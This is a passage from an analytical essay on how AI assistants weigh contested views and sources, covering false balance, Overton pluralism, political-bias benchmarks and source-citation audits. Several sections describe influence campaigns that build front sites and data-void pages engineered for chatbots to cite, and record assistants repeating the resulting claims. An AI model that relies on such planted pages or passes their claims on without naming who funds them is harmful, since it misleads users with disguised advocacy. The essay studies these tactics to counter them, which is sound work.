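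Assistants can't simply copy Wikipedia's rule, because editors work out a view's prominence over months of reading and arguing, while an assistant may read ten pages in a few seconds. If it finds the claim that a carbon tax doesn't cut emissions on two of those pages, that doesn't mean a fifth of the research supports the claim. The assistant would do better to take the proportions from a survey of experts or a systematic review, in which researchers gather all the studies on a question.

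The BBC requires "due impartiality", which it defines as impartiality that is "adequate and appropriate to the output". The word "due" gives editors a lot of discretion, so they don't have to balance every view with its opposite or stay neutral about basic democratic principles. A 2007 report for the BBC's governing body compared impartiality to a wagon wheel instead of a seesaw, since most arguments have more than two sides.

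Applying the rule has been harder. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage and found that it sometimes gave too much attention to marginal opinions, including on climate change. In 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who campaigned against climate policies, wrongly said on Radio 4 that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the past decade, and the presenter didn't correct him. The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, found that the BBC had broken its rules. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need to include outright deniers of climate change, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny a football result.

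The 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was a harder case because it combined a question of values with a forecast. In a poll of British economists that May, 88% said that leaving the EU and its single market would probably damage growth over the next five years. Critics complained that the BBC kept pairing an economist from this majority with one from the small minority. Giving the two campaigns equal airtime was defensible, since economists have no special authority on whether Britain should make its own laws, but giving the two economic forecasts equal standing was much less defensible.

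### What false balance does to readers

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), the classic study of false balance, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, and about 6% presented only the human contribution. The remaining 6% stressed doubts about it.

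Some of that balance wasn't false when the newspapers printed it. In 1990 the IPCC said that the warming so far might be largely natural, and it didn't attribute most of the recent warming to human activity until 2001. Newspapers have also changed. In *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (2021), Lucy McAllister and colleagues examined nearly 5,000 articles from five countries and found that about 90% of those from 2005 to 2019 represented the science accurately.

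In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler told all participants how many experts on a panel supported each side of a question, and also showed some of them comments from one expert on each side. The comments made it harder to tell questions with a strong expert consensus from questions without one. When there was a strong consensus, people who had read the comments were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. An assistant that adds "most economists disagree" to a pair of opposing quotations may therefore not undo the impression that the quotations create.

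Megan Imundo and David Rapp reported more encouraging results in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022). In three experiments, reading texts that presented acceptance and denial of climate change as equally valid lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree. A statement of how strongly scientists support one side reduced this effect. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a number on a panel's scorecard is easier to ignore than a sentence explaining what the number means. An assistant should probably include such a sentence and leave out the minority's quotation, unless the minority's argument is worth knowing for its own sake.

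Leaving a factual dispute unresolved may also affect how people feel about politics. In a 2011 experiment by Raymond Pingree, people read a news story in which politicians disagreed about facts. In one version the reporter repeated both claims without comment, and in another the reporter checked them. The unchecked version could leave readers less confident in their ability to find out the truth about politics. Pingree speculated that these readers might stop following politics or tolerate more dishonesty from politicians, though the experiment didn't test that. An assistant has less excuse than a reporter on deadline for leaving a dispute unresolved, since it can often look up the answer while the user waits.

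OpenAI's rules already warn against false neutrality, and assistants may be fairly good at avoiding it on well-known scientific questions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found that none of the three small open models it tested retreated into false balance when a user expressed doubt about climate change, vaccines or evolution. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, Meta's Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. But on vaccines, its rebuttals of common myths became slightly weaker. After five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, it also stated the basic facts less firmly, though it corrected myths more firmly. These models are much weaker than the assistants most people use, and there is no such well-rehearsed consensus on a carbon tax for a model to repeat.

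### The case against proportional room

Dividing room proportionally gives a lot of power to whoever rates the sources. If editors or developers count only certain publications as reliable, and divide the room by prominence in those publications, they have largely decided the answer before anyone asks. Conservatives make this complaint about Wikipedia, and it would be just as serious if the raters leaned the other way.

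The expert-support rule can also protect a mistaken consensus. In a survey published in 1979, 90% of American economists agreed, some of them with reservations, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger reported that New Jersey's fast-food restaurants had not cut jobs after the state raised its minimum wage. An assistant following the rule at the time would have given their study a sentence at most. Economists still argue about job losses, and few would now call the question settled.

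Facebook made a similar mistake in February 2021 when, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, it began removing posts claiming that the Covid-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, while investigations into the virus's origin were still under way. Removing a post is much harsher than giving its claim a short paragraph, but both require judging which views deserve to be heard.

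Defenders of proportional room can reply that equal room requires the same judgement, because somebody still has to decide which views count as sides. Nobody gives equal room to flat-earthers, for example. Equal room also does harm whenever the consensus is right. Dissenters like Card and Krueger are far outnumbered by those whose claims came to nothing, and readers can't tell in advance which kind they are reading.

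A stronger reply is that ratings can rest on conduct outsiders can see. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that people without expertise can assess whether experts are honest and whether they respond to the evidence and arguments others raise against them. Card and Krueger did well by this standard. When critics collected payroll records that seemed to show job losses, the two economists re-examined the question using official employment data. A think tank that repeats a figure for years without mentioning a published rebuttal does badly, whatever its politics.

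Neither reply shows that raters will be fair in practice, so it matters whether anyone can check them. Wikipedia's editors argue in public about how much weight a view deserves, but the companies behind assistants mostly don't publish how they rank sources. This makes the objection much stronger against assistants.

An assistant is less likely to entrench a mistake if it divides space by the strength of the evidence rather than by how many experts hold each view. One very good study can change the balance of evidence in a week, even though a profession may take twenty years to change its mind. An assistant can also treat a minority view well in little space by stating its best argument and linking to it. In 1994, two sentences on Card and Krueger would have been enough for a curious reader to find the paper.

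### Answers that cover every reasonable view

Some AI researchers think an assistant should try to present every reasonable view in a single answer. They call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time. Developers may have unintentionally moved some way towards it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that models seemed to give less varied answers after being trained to be helpful, largely because they had begun to combine several possible answers in one long response.

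Under the usual definition, an answer is reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second condition is the behavioural test again, and by that test, denying that humans are warming the planet would count as reasonable in the United States. The definition is therefore much safer to use for questions of value than for questions of fact.

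Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, avoided most of this problem by choosing questions that facts alone can't settle. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented what they thought. The researchers grouped people by their votes and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people in that group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average. Then

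coverage = viewpoints that the answer covers / all viewpoints on the question

The participants fell into six groups on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the views of two groups, for a score of 0.33, and the other seven models covered none. Those two groups contained about 66% of the participants, so o4-mini scored 0.66 on a second version of the measure that weights each viewpoint by its support.

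The eight models averaged about 0.39 across all 60 questions. Even when the team counted a viewpoint as covered if any model covered it, the score was only 0.69. On climate policy, three models covered no viewpoint, and four covered only a viewpoint that about 5% of participants held. Only o4-mini satisfied the group that contained 80% of participants.

These low scores may exaggerate how much the answers left out. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint with 5% support belonged to around three people. The method found 19 viewpoints on firing government workers, and an answer that covered all 19 would be hard to read. People may also give a low rating to an answer that includes their view but spends half its length on the opposite one, so even a balanced answer could score as covering nobody's view.

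That problem may help explain another result. Among seven models from an earlier study of political slant, those with better coverage tended to seem more slanted to readers. The correlation was −0.41, which is far too weak to rely on with only seven models. But a bland answer could plausibly seem neutral because it leaves out everyone's actual reasons.

The team later used an AI judge to estimate scores for three newer models on the 15 most political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the differences suggest that greater general ability doesn't by itself produce broader answers.

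A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity as well:

validity = views in the answer that people really hold / all views in the answer

Suppose people hold five views on a carbon tax and an answer presents eight views, only four of which are real. Its coverage is 4/5, or 80%, but its validity is 4/8, or 50%. Such padding is a real risk. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) asked models to count the distinct opinions in a set of arguments, and the models tended to find too many.

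Models may also be unable or unwilling to present some positions. *POW* (2025) mapped which political positions various models would argue for. Most wouldn't argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for combining free markets with personal liberty. That combination is a mainstream outlook in many countries, so leaving it out is hard to defend. The range of positions widened with successive versions of Meta's Llama, which suggests that developers can change it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that taught even fairly small models to give several views in one answer.

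On a contested policy, an assistant could reasonably aim to include every view that a large group holds and the best-supported minority views, and to say that others exist. It also has to do this when the user has already taken a side. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models covered a narrower range of views once a user's own belief was revealed. Someone who writes "I think carbon taxes are a scam, but are they worth it?" may therefore get a narrower range of arguments than someone who just asks the question.

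## How should assistants treat pages that advocates write for them to cite?

Advocates have a reason to publish pages that few people will visit, because an assistant may cite them. The advocate's argument then reaches people inside an answer that looks neutral. Many of these pages are legal and contain accurate facts. The difficulty is using them without presenting them as independent evidence.

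### Why a new page can get cited

An assistant can find thousands of pages on a broad question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, but on a narrow question it may find only an advocate's page. Researchers call this lack of other sources a data void. Suppose the fictional Larkfield Institute published a separate page on restaurant jobs for each of Ohio's 88 counties. If someone in Knox County asked how a $17 minimum wage would affect local restaurants, an assistant might find only the institute's page for that county.

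Breaking news creates data voids too. Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence office on foreign influence, describes an example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Researchers connected it to a Russia-linked group. By the next morning Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the accusation, and the pages that AI Overview cited didn't mention it. Brandt thinks chatbots are most likely to repeat false claims in the first hours, before anyone has published an authoritative rebuttal. She adds that the group may not have been targeting chatbots.

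Assistants also cite many little-known sites. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 7,675 different sites. The 25 most-cited sites accounted for less than a quarter of the citations, and 59.1% of the sites were cited only once.

Retrieval favours pages that closely match the question. An advocate can title a page "Will a $17 minimum wage close restaurants?", which is almost what a user would type, while an economist might title a paper "Employment Effects of Wage Floors in Limited-Service Restaurants".

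An assistant that doesn't know the reputation of a new site's publisher may also judge the site by what is on it, such as footnotes, tables and a description of itself as an independent institute. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* quotes Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, as saying that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations. This is an informed opinion, not an experimental result. If she is right, the problem is hard to fix, because careful research has footnotes too and an assistant can't treat them as a warning sign.

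### The Ballot Brief and the fake local papers

Ben Torres Ezrick, who has worked at Google, Zoom and the video site Rumble, used AI agents to build The Ballot Brief, a voter guide he hoped both people and chatbots would use. By his count, Microsoft's AI systems referred to the guide more than 680,000 times in 30 days. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (2026), by Duncan and Schaul of *The Washington Post*, is the original source of the figures of 22% for ChatGPT and 75% for Copilot.

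Those percentages come from an unusual request. With the data firm Promptwatch, the *Post* gave six companies' chatbots an address in each of about 3,100 counties and asked for a guide to every race there and to what the candidates say about the biggest issues. Few sites try to cover so many candidates, so the test included many data voids. Ballotpedia, an established site with about 90 staff, does try, but faulty security settings had been blocking ChatGPT from it. The Ballot Brief would probably do much worse on a question like "Should the minimum wage go up?"

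It also isn't clearly an advocacy site. Werdmuller calls its founder, Ezrick, right-wing because he was recently Rumble's chief marketing officer, but the faults that the *Post* described were errors. For example, the site merged two candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, a mistake that Copilot repeated. Ezrick runs the site under his own name, says he strives for accuracy, and changed how it works after seeing the *Post*'s findings. The case matters here because a campaign with much worse intentions could get assistants to repeat its claims in the same way.

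The *Post*, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, shared its results with the company, and ChatGPT's figure then fell to 4% in a second round of tests. OpenAI said it acts when people report problems. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Claude relied on nonprofits' voter guides in the first round but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second, and Anthropic didn't explain the change. So a developer can demote a site within days of a newspaper pointing it out, but another assistant may start citing the same site in the meantime.

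ChatGPT picked up fake local news sites that Google's products largely avoided. These sites were plain advocacy. NPR's report of 30 October described ten of them, each promoting one Democratic candidate. Google's success suggests that a search system can keep such sites out, though the reason may be a general preference for older sites as much as any effort to detect fakes.

Political groups have run sites like these for years. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 of them. The sites had names like the *Milwaukee Metro Times* and mixed notes on local sports teams with stories that helped Democrats. On the right, the Metric Media network has offered campaigns a news platform and services such as Facebook advertising and robocalls, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Older networks had to find readers, often by paying for advertisements, but a site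 that an assistant cites can avoid that expense.

### Israel's two contracts

Israel's government has paid for two separate projects. One is a $46.5 million contract with Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. The firm's filings with the US Justice Department mention "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract* (2026). The team built nine websites to suit what AI platforms seem likely to surface and tested them on its own mock platform, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026).

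The other is a smaller pilot. The Jerusalem Post reports that an agreement of 30 April 2026 gave Piro, a firm co-founded by the film producer Daniel Rosenberg, $900,000 for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". 404 Media found an invoice for a further $100,000. Piro's new website, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, began publishing on 6 August. It put out 124 reports in nine days, more than 560,000 words in all, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). The reports average about 4,500 words, and none has a named author. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of them through an AI-writing detector, which flagged 11 with high confidence.

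Many of the titles are questions, such as Hanover Institute's *Do AIPAC-Backed Members of Congress Vote Differently on Israel Aid?* (2026; AIPAC is the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington). The reports are surprisingly measured. One described the theory that foreign donations to universities explain antisemitic incidents as "weak and full of exceptions", although Israel's prime minister has promoted it. Others cast doubt on UNICEF's figures for damage in Gaza, and many end by linking their subject to rising antisemitism. According to the site, the research it cites is peer-reviewed and academic, but it often cites the Israeli army and foreign ministry.

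Rosenberg told *Politico* that his firm was putting accurate, sourced facts on the record and countering misinformation about Israel. Havas Media, the French firm through which the money passed, did not comment. Piro's filings don't mention language models, according to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. But Piro's website offers "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", so it is fairly clear that the work was meant to influence them.

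It is less clear whether any of this worked. YAC News reports that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited the Israeli-funded material, but ynet's *A Fictitious Institute and Hundreds of Articles* (Wolman, 2026) reports that by late August Israeli officials were conceding that the results were far from impressive. Israel and Palestine is one of the most heavily covered subjects in the world, so even 124 reports are a small share of what is written about it. The same effort spent on a county zoning dispute might well dominate AI assistants' answers.

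Several of these accounts come from outlets with a political position. The Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, wants a more restrained US foreign policy and has published its own research criticising Israel's lobbying. This matters little when reporting the payments, which anyone can check in the filings, but it matters more when deciding whether "fake" is a fair description, since many think tanks with real offices also publish what their funders like.

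### Open and concealed advocacy

Any group is entitled to make its work easy to find. If Larkfield gives its report a clear title, puts the main estimate at the top and allows AI crawlers, it is doing what universities and newspapers also do. An assistant that cites the report can name Larkfield and mention the restaurant chains. A rule against pages optimised for search would exclude much of the useful web and favour groups rich or famous enough to be found without optimising.

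Concealment is different because it keeps attribution from working, as with The Alaska Independent. If the same restaurant chains secretly set up a site called the Ohio Wage Monitor, readers couldn't tell from the name that the chains had an interest. Looking up the name wouldn't help if readers could find only the site's own description.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by actors who hide their identity or intentions. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The operation's posts reached few people, according to Brandt. OpenAI applied this definition to people who use ChatGPT, but the definition would also work for pages that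 ChatGPT reads.

The Hanover Institute falls in between. A small notice at the foot of its website states that Piro created it on behalf of the Israeli government's advertising agency. Parscale's sites carry notices too, and the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* describes his work as relatively transparent for a foreign agent. In the same article, Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, calls Israel's efforts "anything but normal lobbying activity". Both descriptions seem fair, because visitors to the Hanover Institute's site can find out who pays for it, but its name, layout and lack of authors discourage them from wondering.

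An assistant can test its answer by asking whether someone who reads only that answer would learn who is behind the claim. An answer citing the ten sites that NPR described would fail this test unless the assistant managed to trace their owners. The Hanover Institute's page does disclose who is behind it, but displays the disclosure badly. If the assistant writes only "a report by the Hanover Institute", its readers won't see that disclosure at all.

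### Looking for the owner

The most direct remedy is to find out who runs an unfamiliar site before citing it. Sometimes this is easy. The Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May 2026, according to Novaknown, and after the Juneau Independent named the site's publisher on 7 August, a search for the site's name could have shown who ran it. But the two names are so similar that a careless check could also mislabel the Juneau Independent, the newsroom that exposed the site, as partisan.

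Identifying other owners takes investigation. The Columbia Journalism Review connected a site called the Morning Mirror to Forward Majority, a political action committee that helps Democrats, partly because file names in an advertisement's code contained "FwdMaj". An assistant won't do that kind of research while a user waits for an answer about wages.

Answers with citations in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study averaged about nine citations, so checking every publisher could mean nine extra searches per answer. Developers could save and reuse the results, but about 4,500 of the sites in that study appeared only once. It would be more practical to check only when a disputed claim depends on an unfamiliar site. Identifying the publisher also doesn't establish accuracy. Anyone could have found out who owned the Ballot Brief, but the information about Senator Husted's record would still have been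 wrong.

If the search for an owner fails, an assistant can decline to rest a claim on the site. Suppose the Ohio Wage Monitor reports that higher wages closed one in eight restaurants in Columbus. If the user has asked about that figure, the assistant could write:

> The figure comes from the Ohio Wage Monitor. I couldn't find out who runs that site, and I found no other source for the figure.

If the user hasn't asked about the figure, the assistant should leave it out, since people may remember a striking number after they forget the warning. It can instead say that it found little reliable local evidence. Brandt similarly wants chatbots to say when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do.

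A rule that excludes sites without a named owner would do some harm, mostly to small outlets. If 50 of 1,000 new local news sites were fronts for campaigns, the rule might exclude 40 of them. If a tenth of the 950 honest sites also named no owner, because a volunteer never wrote an "About" page or a critic of the local sheriff prefers to stay anonymous, the rule would exclude 95 of those. About 70% of the excluded sites would then be honest. These numbers are invented, and the share would be lower where fronts are more common, but the example gives a reason to treat a missing owner as grounds for more checking, not as proof of bad faith. An anonymous site can also point an assistant to a court record or a payroll dataset that the assistant can cite directly.

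### Checking the claim

An assistant can often avoid the ownership question by tracing a claim to whoever published it first. Popular Information, an independent newsletter, found that the Peach State Post, a site belonging to the Republican-aligned group One Nation, had reproduced an entire story by 11Alive, an Atlanta television station. The copy linked to the original at the end. An assistant that followed the link and cited 11Alive would credit the original reporters without making One Nation's site look more respectable.

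Tracing a claim to its source is easy when the copy links to the original, and much harder when someone has used AI to reword it. Tracing also doesn't undo the advocate's choice of material. One Hanover Institute report cites a 2022 poll in which 47% of Israeli Jews agreed that their army is the most moral in the world. An assistant could cite the pollster instead of Hanover, and the poll might be sound, but a contractor for Israel would still have chosen which poll the user hears about. To correct for that, the assistant has to run its own search on the question.

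An assistant can also look for independent confirmation from a second source with its own evidence. Checking Congress's records would have caught the error about Husted, but checking a second AI-written voter guide might not have, because it could have copied the first. Allaham and Diakopoulos estimate that about 16% of the cited pages they could read were AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. They checked 200 of these pages by hand and found none that disclosed the use of AI. The true share may be higher, since their detection program missed almost a third of the articles in a test on sites known for AI-written news. AI-written pages can be accurate, but several may rely on the same source without disclosing it.

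Requiring confirmation hurts outlets that report things first. When a new local site reveals that a restaurant chain has underpaid its staff, no other outlet has the story at first, and an assistant may be unable to tell the report from a fabrication. Rather than drop the report, the assistant should attribute it to the site, mention that nobody else seems to have confirmed it yet, and give more weight to reports that name their witnesses or publish their documents.

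### Ratings and disclosure laws

Developers could leave part of this work to outside raters. A rating service can study a whole network once and warn every assistant about it, which makes more sense than having each assistant investigate each site while answering. But raters are slower than publishers. The Hanover Institute published its 124 reports in less time than a careful review of a new outlet would probably take.

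How an assistant treats unrated sites matters more than the ratings themselves. Ignoring them excludes most new front sites but also nearly every new newsroom, while treating them as normal lets anyone escape a bad rating by registering another domain name. Ratings seem most useful as a reason to look more closely at a site. Lists of trusted suppliers have limits too. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicised partnerships for reliable election information, yet *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found frequent errors, often because the chatbots had cited AI-made sites.

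Governments can put the duty on publishers instead. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register and label their material. Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026), a page on one of Parscale's sites, argues that the Palestinian Authority still pays prisoners and the families of "martyrs". The copy in the Justice Department's files carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes it "on behalf of the State of Israel". Much of what reporters know about both Israeli contracts comes from such filings, so the law has been useful even though the notices are easy to miss.

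The law doesn't cover Americans who campaign for American causes. One Nation is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, and a covert Russian operation is unlikely to file anything. Requiring every group to publish its donors would expose people who have good reasons to stay private, as the NAACP argued in 1958. A narrower law could require any site that presents itself as a news outlet or research institute to name the organisation that runs it. One Nation would have to put its name on the Peach State Post but could keep its donors secret. Even this would burden the anonymous critic of the sheriff, so the law would need an exemption for individuals, which campaigns would probably try to exploit.

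Readers who see only the assistant's answer don't benefit from a disclosure law unless the assistant passes the information on. Software that extracts a page's main text can easily drop a notice at the foot of the page. Publishers could repeat the notice in the page's code in a standard form, and developers could make sure their assistants read it. An assistant citing the page on payments to prisoners could then begin the sentence with "A website that Israel's government pays for argues that".

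## How can an assistant's treatment of partisan sources be tested?

AI developers and academics often test assistants for political bias, but they mostly judge the opinions and tone of the answers. An assistant could do very well on most of these tests and still repeat the fictional Larkfield Institute's job-loss estimate without saying that restaurant chains fund the institute.

### What developers measure

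For its October 2025 test, OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angry left-wing to angry right-wing. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 0 the best. An answer could get a worse score for dismissing the user's views, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, leaving out a legitimate side or refusing to engage. The worst model, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models improved on their predecessors' scores by about 30%. Angry left-wing prompts biased the answers more than angry right-wing ones did.

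The penalty for presenting opinions as the model's own comes closest to testing attribution. But an estimate of lost jobs isn't an opinion, so an answer could probably state Larkfield's figure as fact without losing points. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. That is a reasonable way to study one thing at a time, but most of the partisan pages used in answers come from search.

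OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, so the figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers those questions. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published results from this test for newer models.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposite political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health policies. A model scores well on even-handedness if its two responses are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97%, Grok 4 got 96%, two Claude models got 95% and 94%, GPT-5 got 89% and Llama 4 got 66%. Anthropic also measured how often responses acknowledged opposing perspectives, which was highest for Claude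 Opus 4.1 (46%), and how often models refused, which was highest for Llama 4 (9%).

Anthropic sells one of the products it compared, and a Claude model did the grading. Claude also ran with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Still, two rivals scored slightly higher than Claude, so the grader can't have favoured it very heavily.

Newer Claude models score about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Scores this close to the maximum can no longer distinguish the best models. The update also reports that the two models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. They usually looked for current information, then, but these rates don't show which pages they chose or how they described the publishers.

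Outsiders can also check whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models against more than 100 rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20% between developers. This approach helps hold companies to their promises, but it can only test what the rules cover, and the rules hardly mention a source's funding.

### What readers perceive

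Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth gave 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the responses (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the responses leaned left. Readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's, and saw Google's as close to neutral.

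xAI's poor result contrasts with Grok 4's 96% for even-handedness. The Stanford study came out before Grok 4, so the model may have changed, but the two tests also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when someone simply asks whether to abolish the death penalty.

When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the responses less biased and trusted them more. The responses also used words like "balance" and "complex" more often. Developers could easily exploit this, because an answer can sound careful while relying entirely on one side's research. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, accepts that a response that seems neutral may not be accurate and calls neutrality "not a panacea".

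Average scores can also hide opposing biases on different subjects. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall because very liberal positions on some subjects offset very conservative ones on others. An assistant could similarly look even-handed on average if it were harsh on employers' groups in answers about wages and on environmental groups in answers about energy.

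### The Princeton audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project studied ChatGPT's memory using people's own accounts, which most audits don't do. Its browser extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

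ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so some difference between two answers means nothing. The researchers corrected for this with

memory effect = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Some individual changes were much larger. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. An Ohio Republican's answer moved from −1.5 to 0, so a shift towards the user's own party can also make an answer more balanced.

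The Algorithms+Elections Project found that memory made no substantial difference to the sources cited, though answers that used it cited government websites slightly less often. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) found that a user's ideology had no consistent effect on what three AI search models cited in two countries. These results are reassuring about which sources people get, but two answers that cite the same Larkfield report can still describe it very differently.

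### Counting think tanks

*A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005), the best-known attempt to measure slant through sources, counted how often 20 news outlets cited various think tanks and policy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Each member already had a score based on their votes, with higher scores more liberal and the average American voter at about 50. An outlet that cited groups in the same proportions as a member who scored 70 also scored 70.

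In their model, the chance that a speaker with score x cites group j is

exp(a_j + b_j x) / the sum of exp(a_k + b_k x) over all groups k

where b_j measures how much more a group appeals to liberals, and a_j covers other reasons to cite it, such as a reputation for good research. Suppose there are only two groups. The Heritage Foundation has a and b set to 0, and an invented liberal group has a = −2 and b = 0.04. A member who scores 50 will cite them equally often, because exp(−2 + 0.04 × 50) = 1. A newspaper that cites the liberal group twice as often as Heritage will score about 67.

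Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the average voter. Groseclose is openly conservative, and Milyo is now a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute. But they described their method in enough detail for critics to find its weak points.

Nyhan (2012) objects in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* that reporters and politicians cite groups for different reasons. Reporters often need someone who knows the tax code, while politicians mostly want support for a bill. If liberal groups have more such specialists, newspapers will cite them more often regardless of the reporters' politics. In the invented example, suppose reporters value the liberal group's research more than politicians do, so that the group's value of *a* is −1.5 for reporters. A perfectly centrist newspaper would then cite the group about 1.65 times as often as Heritage, and the method would give the newspaper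 a score of 62.5.

Groseclose and Milyo replied that the average score moved by less than three points when they controlled for signs of quality, such as whether a group's staff had titles like "fellow". Nyhan answered that activist groups have adopted the same titles, so these controls put the Family Research Council in the same category as RAND. He also pointed out that Heritage works hard to influence legislators. If this makes Congress cite Heritage more, newspapers will look more liberal by comparison even if their coverage hasn't changed.

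An assistant might cite a progressive institute more often because the institute's research is better or because its website is easier to search. A count of citations can't show whether the cause is one of these or political bias.

An audit's result also depends on the period it covers and the kinds of sources it leaves out. Groseclose and Milyo used less than a year of coverage for some newspapers, much of it from after the September 11 attacks. If an article quoted a Bush administration official and then Amnesty International, they counted only Amnesty, because the official didn't belong to a think tank. Similarly, an assistant that pairs a labour department's page with a union's reply will look tilted in any audit that leaves out government pages.

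A group's score can also depend on who finds the group useful. The American Civil Liberties Union got a surprisingly centrist score largely because it opposed a campaign finance bill, and the bill's conservative opponents repeatedly cited the group. Senator Mitch McConnell accounted for more than an eighth of the ACLU's citations in Congress.

Every count also needs a baseline. Groseclose and Milyo used the average voter, whereas *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) tested its results against both an even split and outside benchmarks. An assistant could look balanced by one of these baselines and biased by another. Nyhan argues that under Groseclose and Milyo's baseline, newspapers would have to change their sources after a big election to stay "unbiased".

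Groseclose and Milyo left out citations that gave a group a political label, because they wanted only cases where the speaker treated the group as a disinterested expert. *The New York Times* labelled conservative groups more often than liberal ones, so including those citations lowered its score by 3.8 points. Applied to assistants, this rule would exclude every answer that properly explained who funds Larkfield. It is therefore a poor measure of overall slant, though it works well for finding answers that don't disclose a source's interest.

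### A test with swapped names

A better test would be to change the publisher named on a page and see what changes in the assistant's answer. The test below is a new proposal that combines parts of published studies, and its results are invented.

Testers take Larkfield's report, which estimates that a $17 minimum wage "could cost up to 400,000 jobs". They make a second copy and change only the source, to the Marlow Center, a fictional union-funded group. They give the assistant one copy at a time and ask whether the minimum wage should go up. Germani and Spitale also changed the author of a fixed text, but they measured whether models agreed with the text, not how the models would present it to a user.

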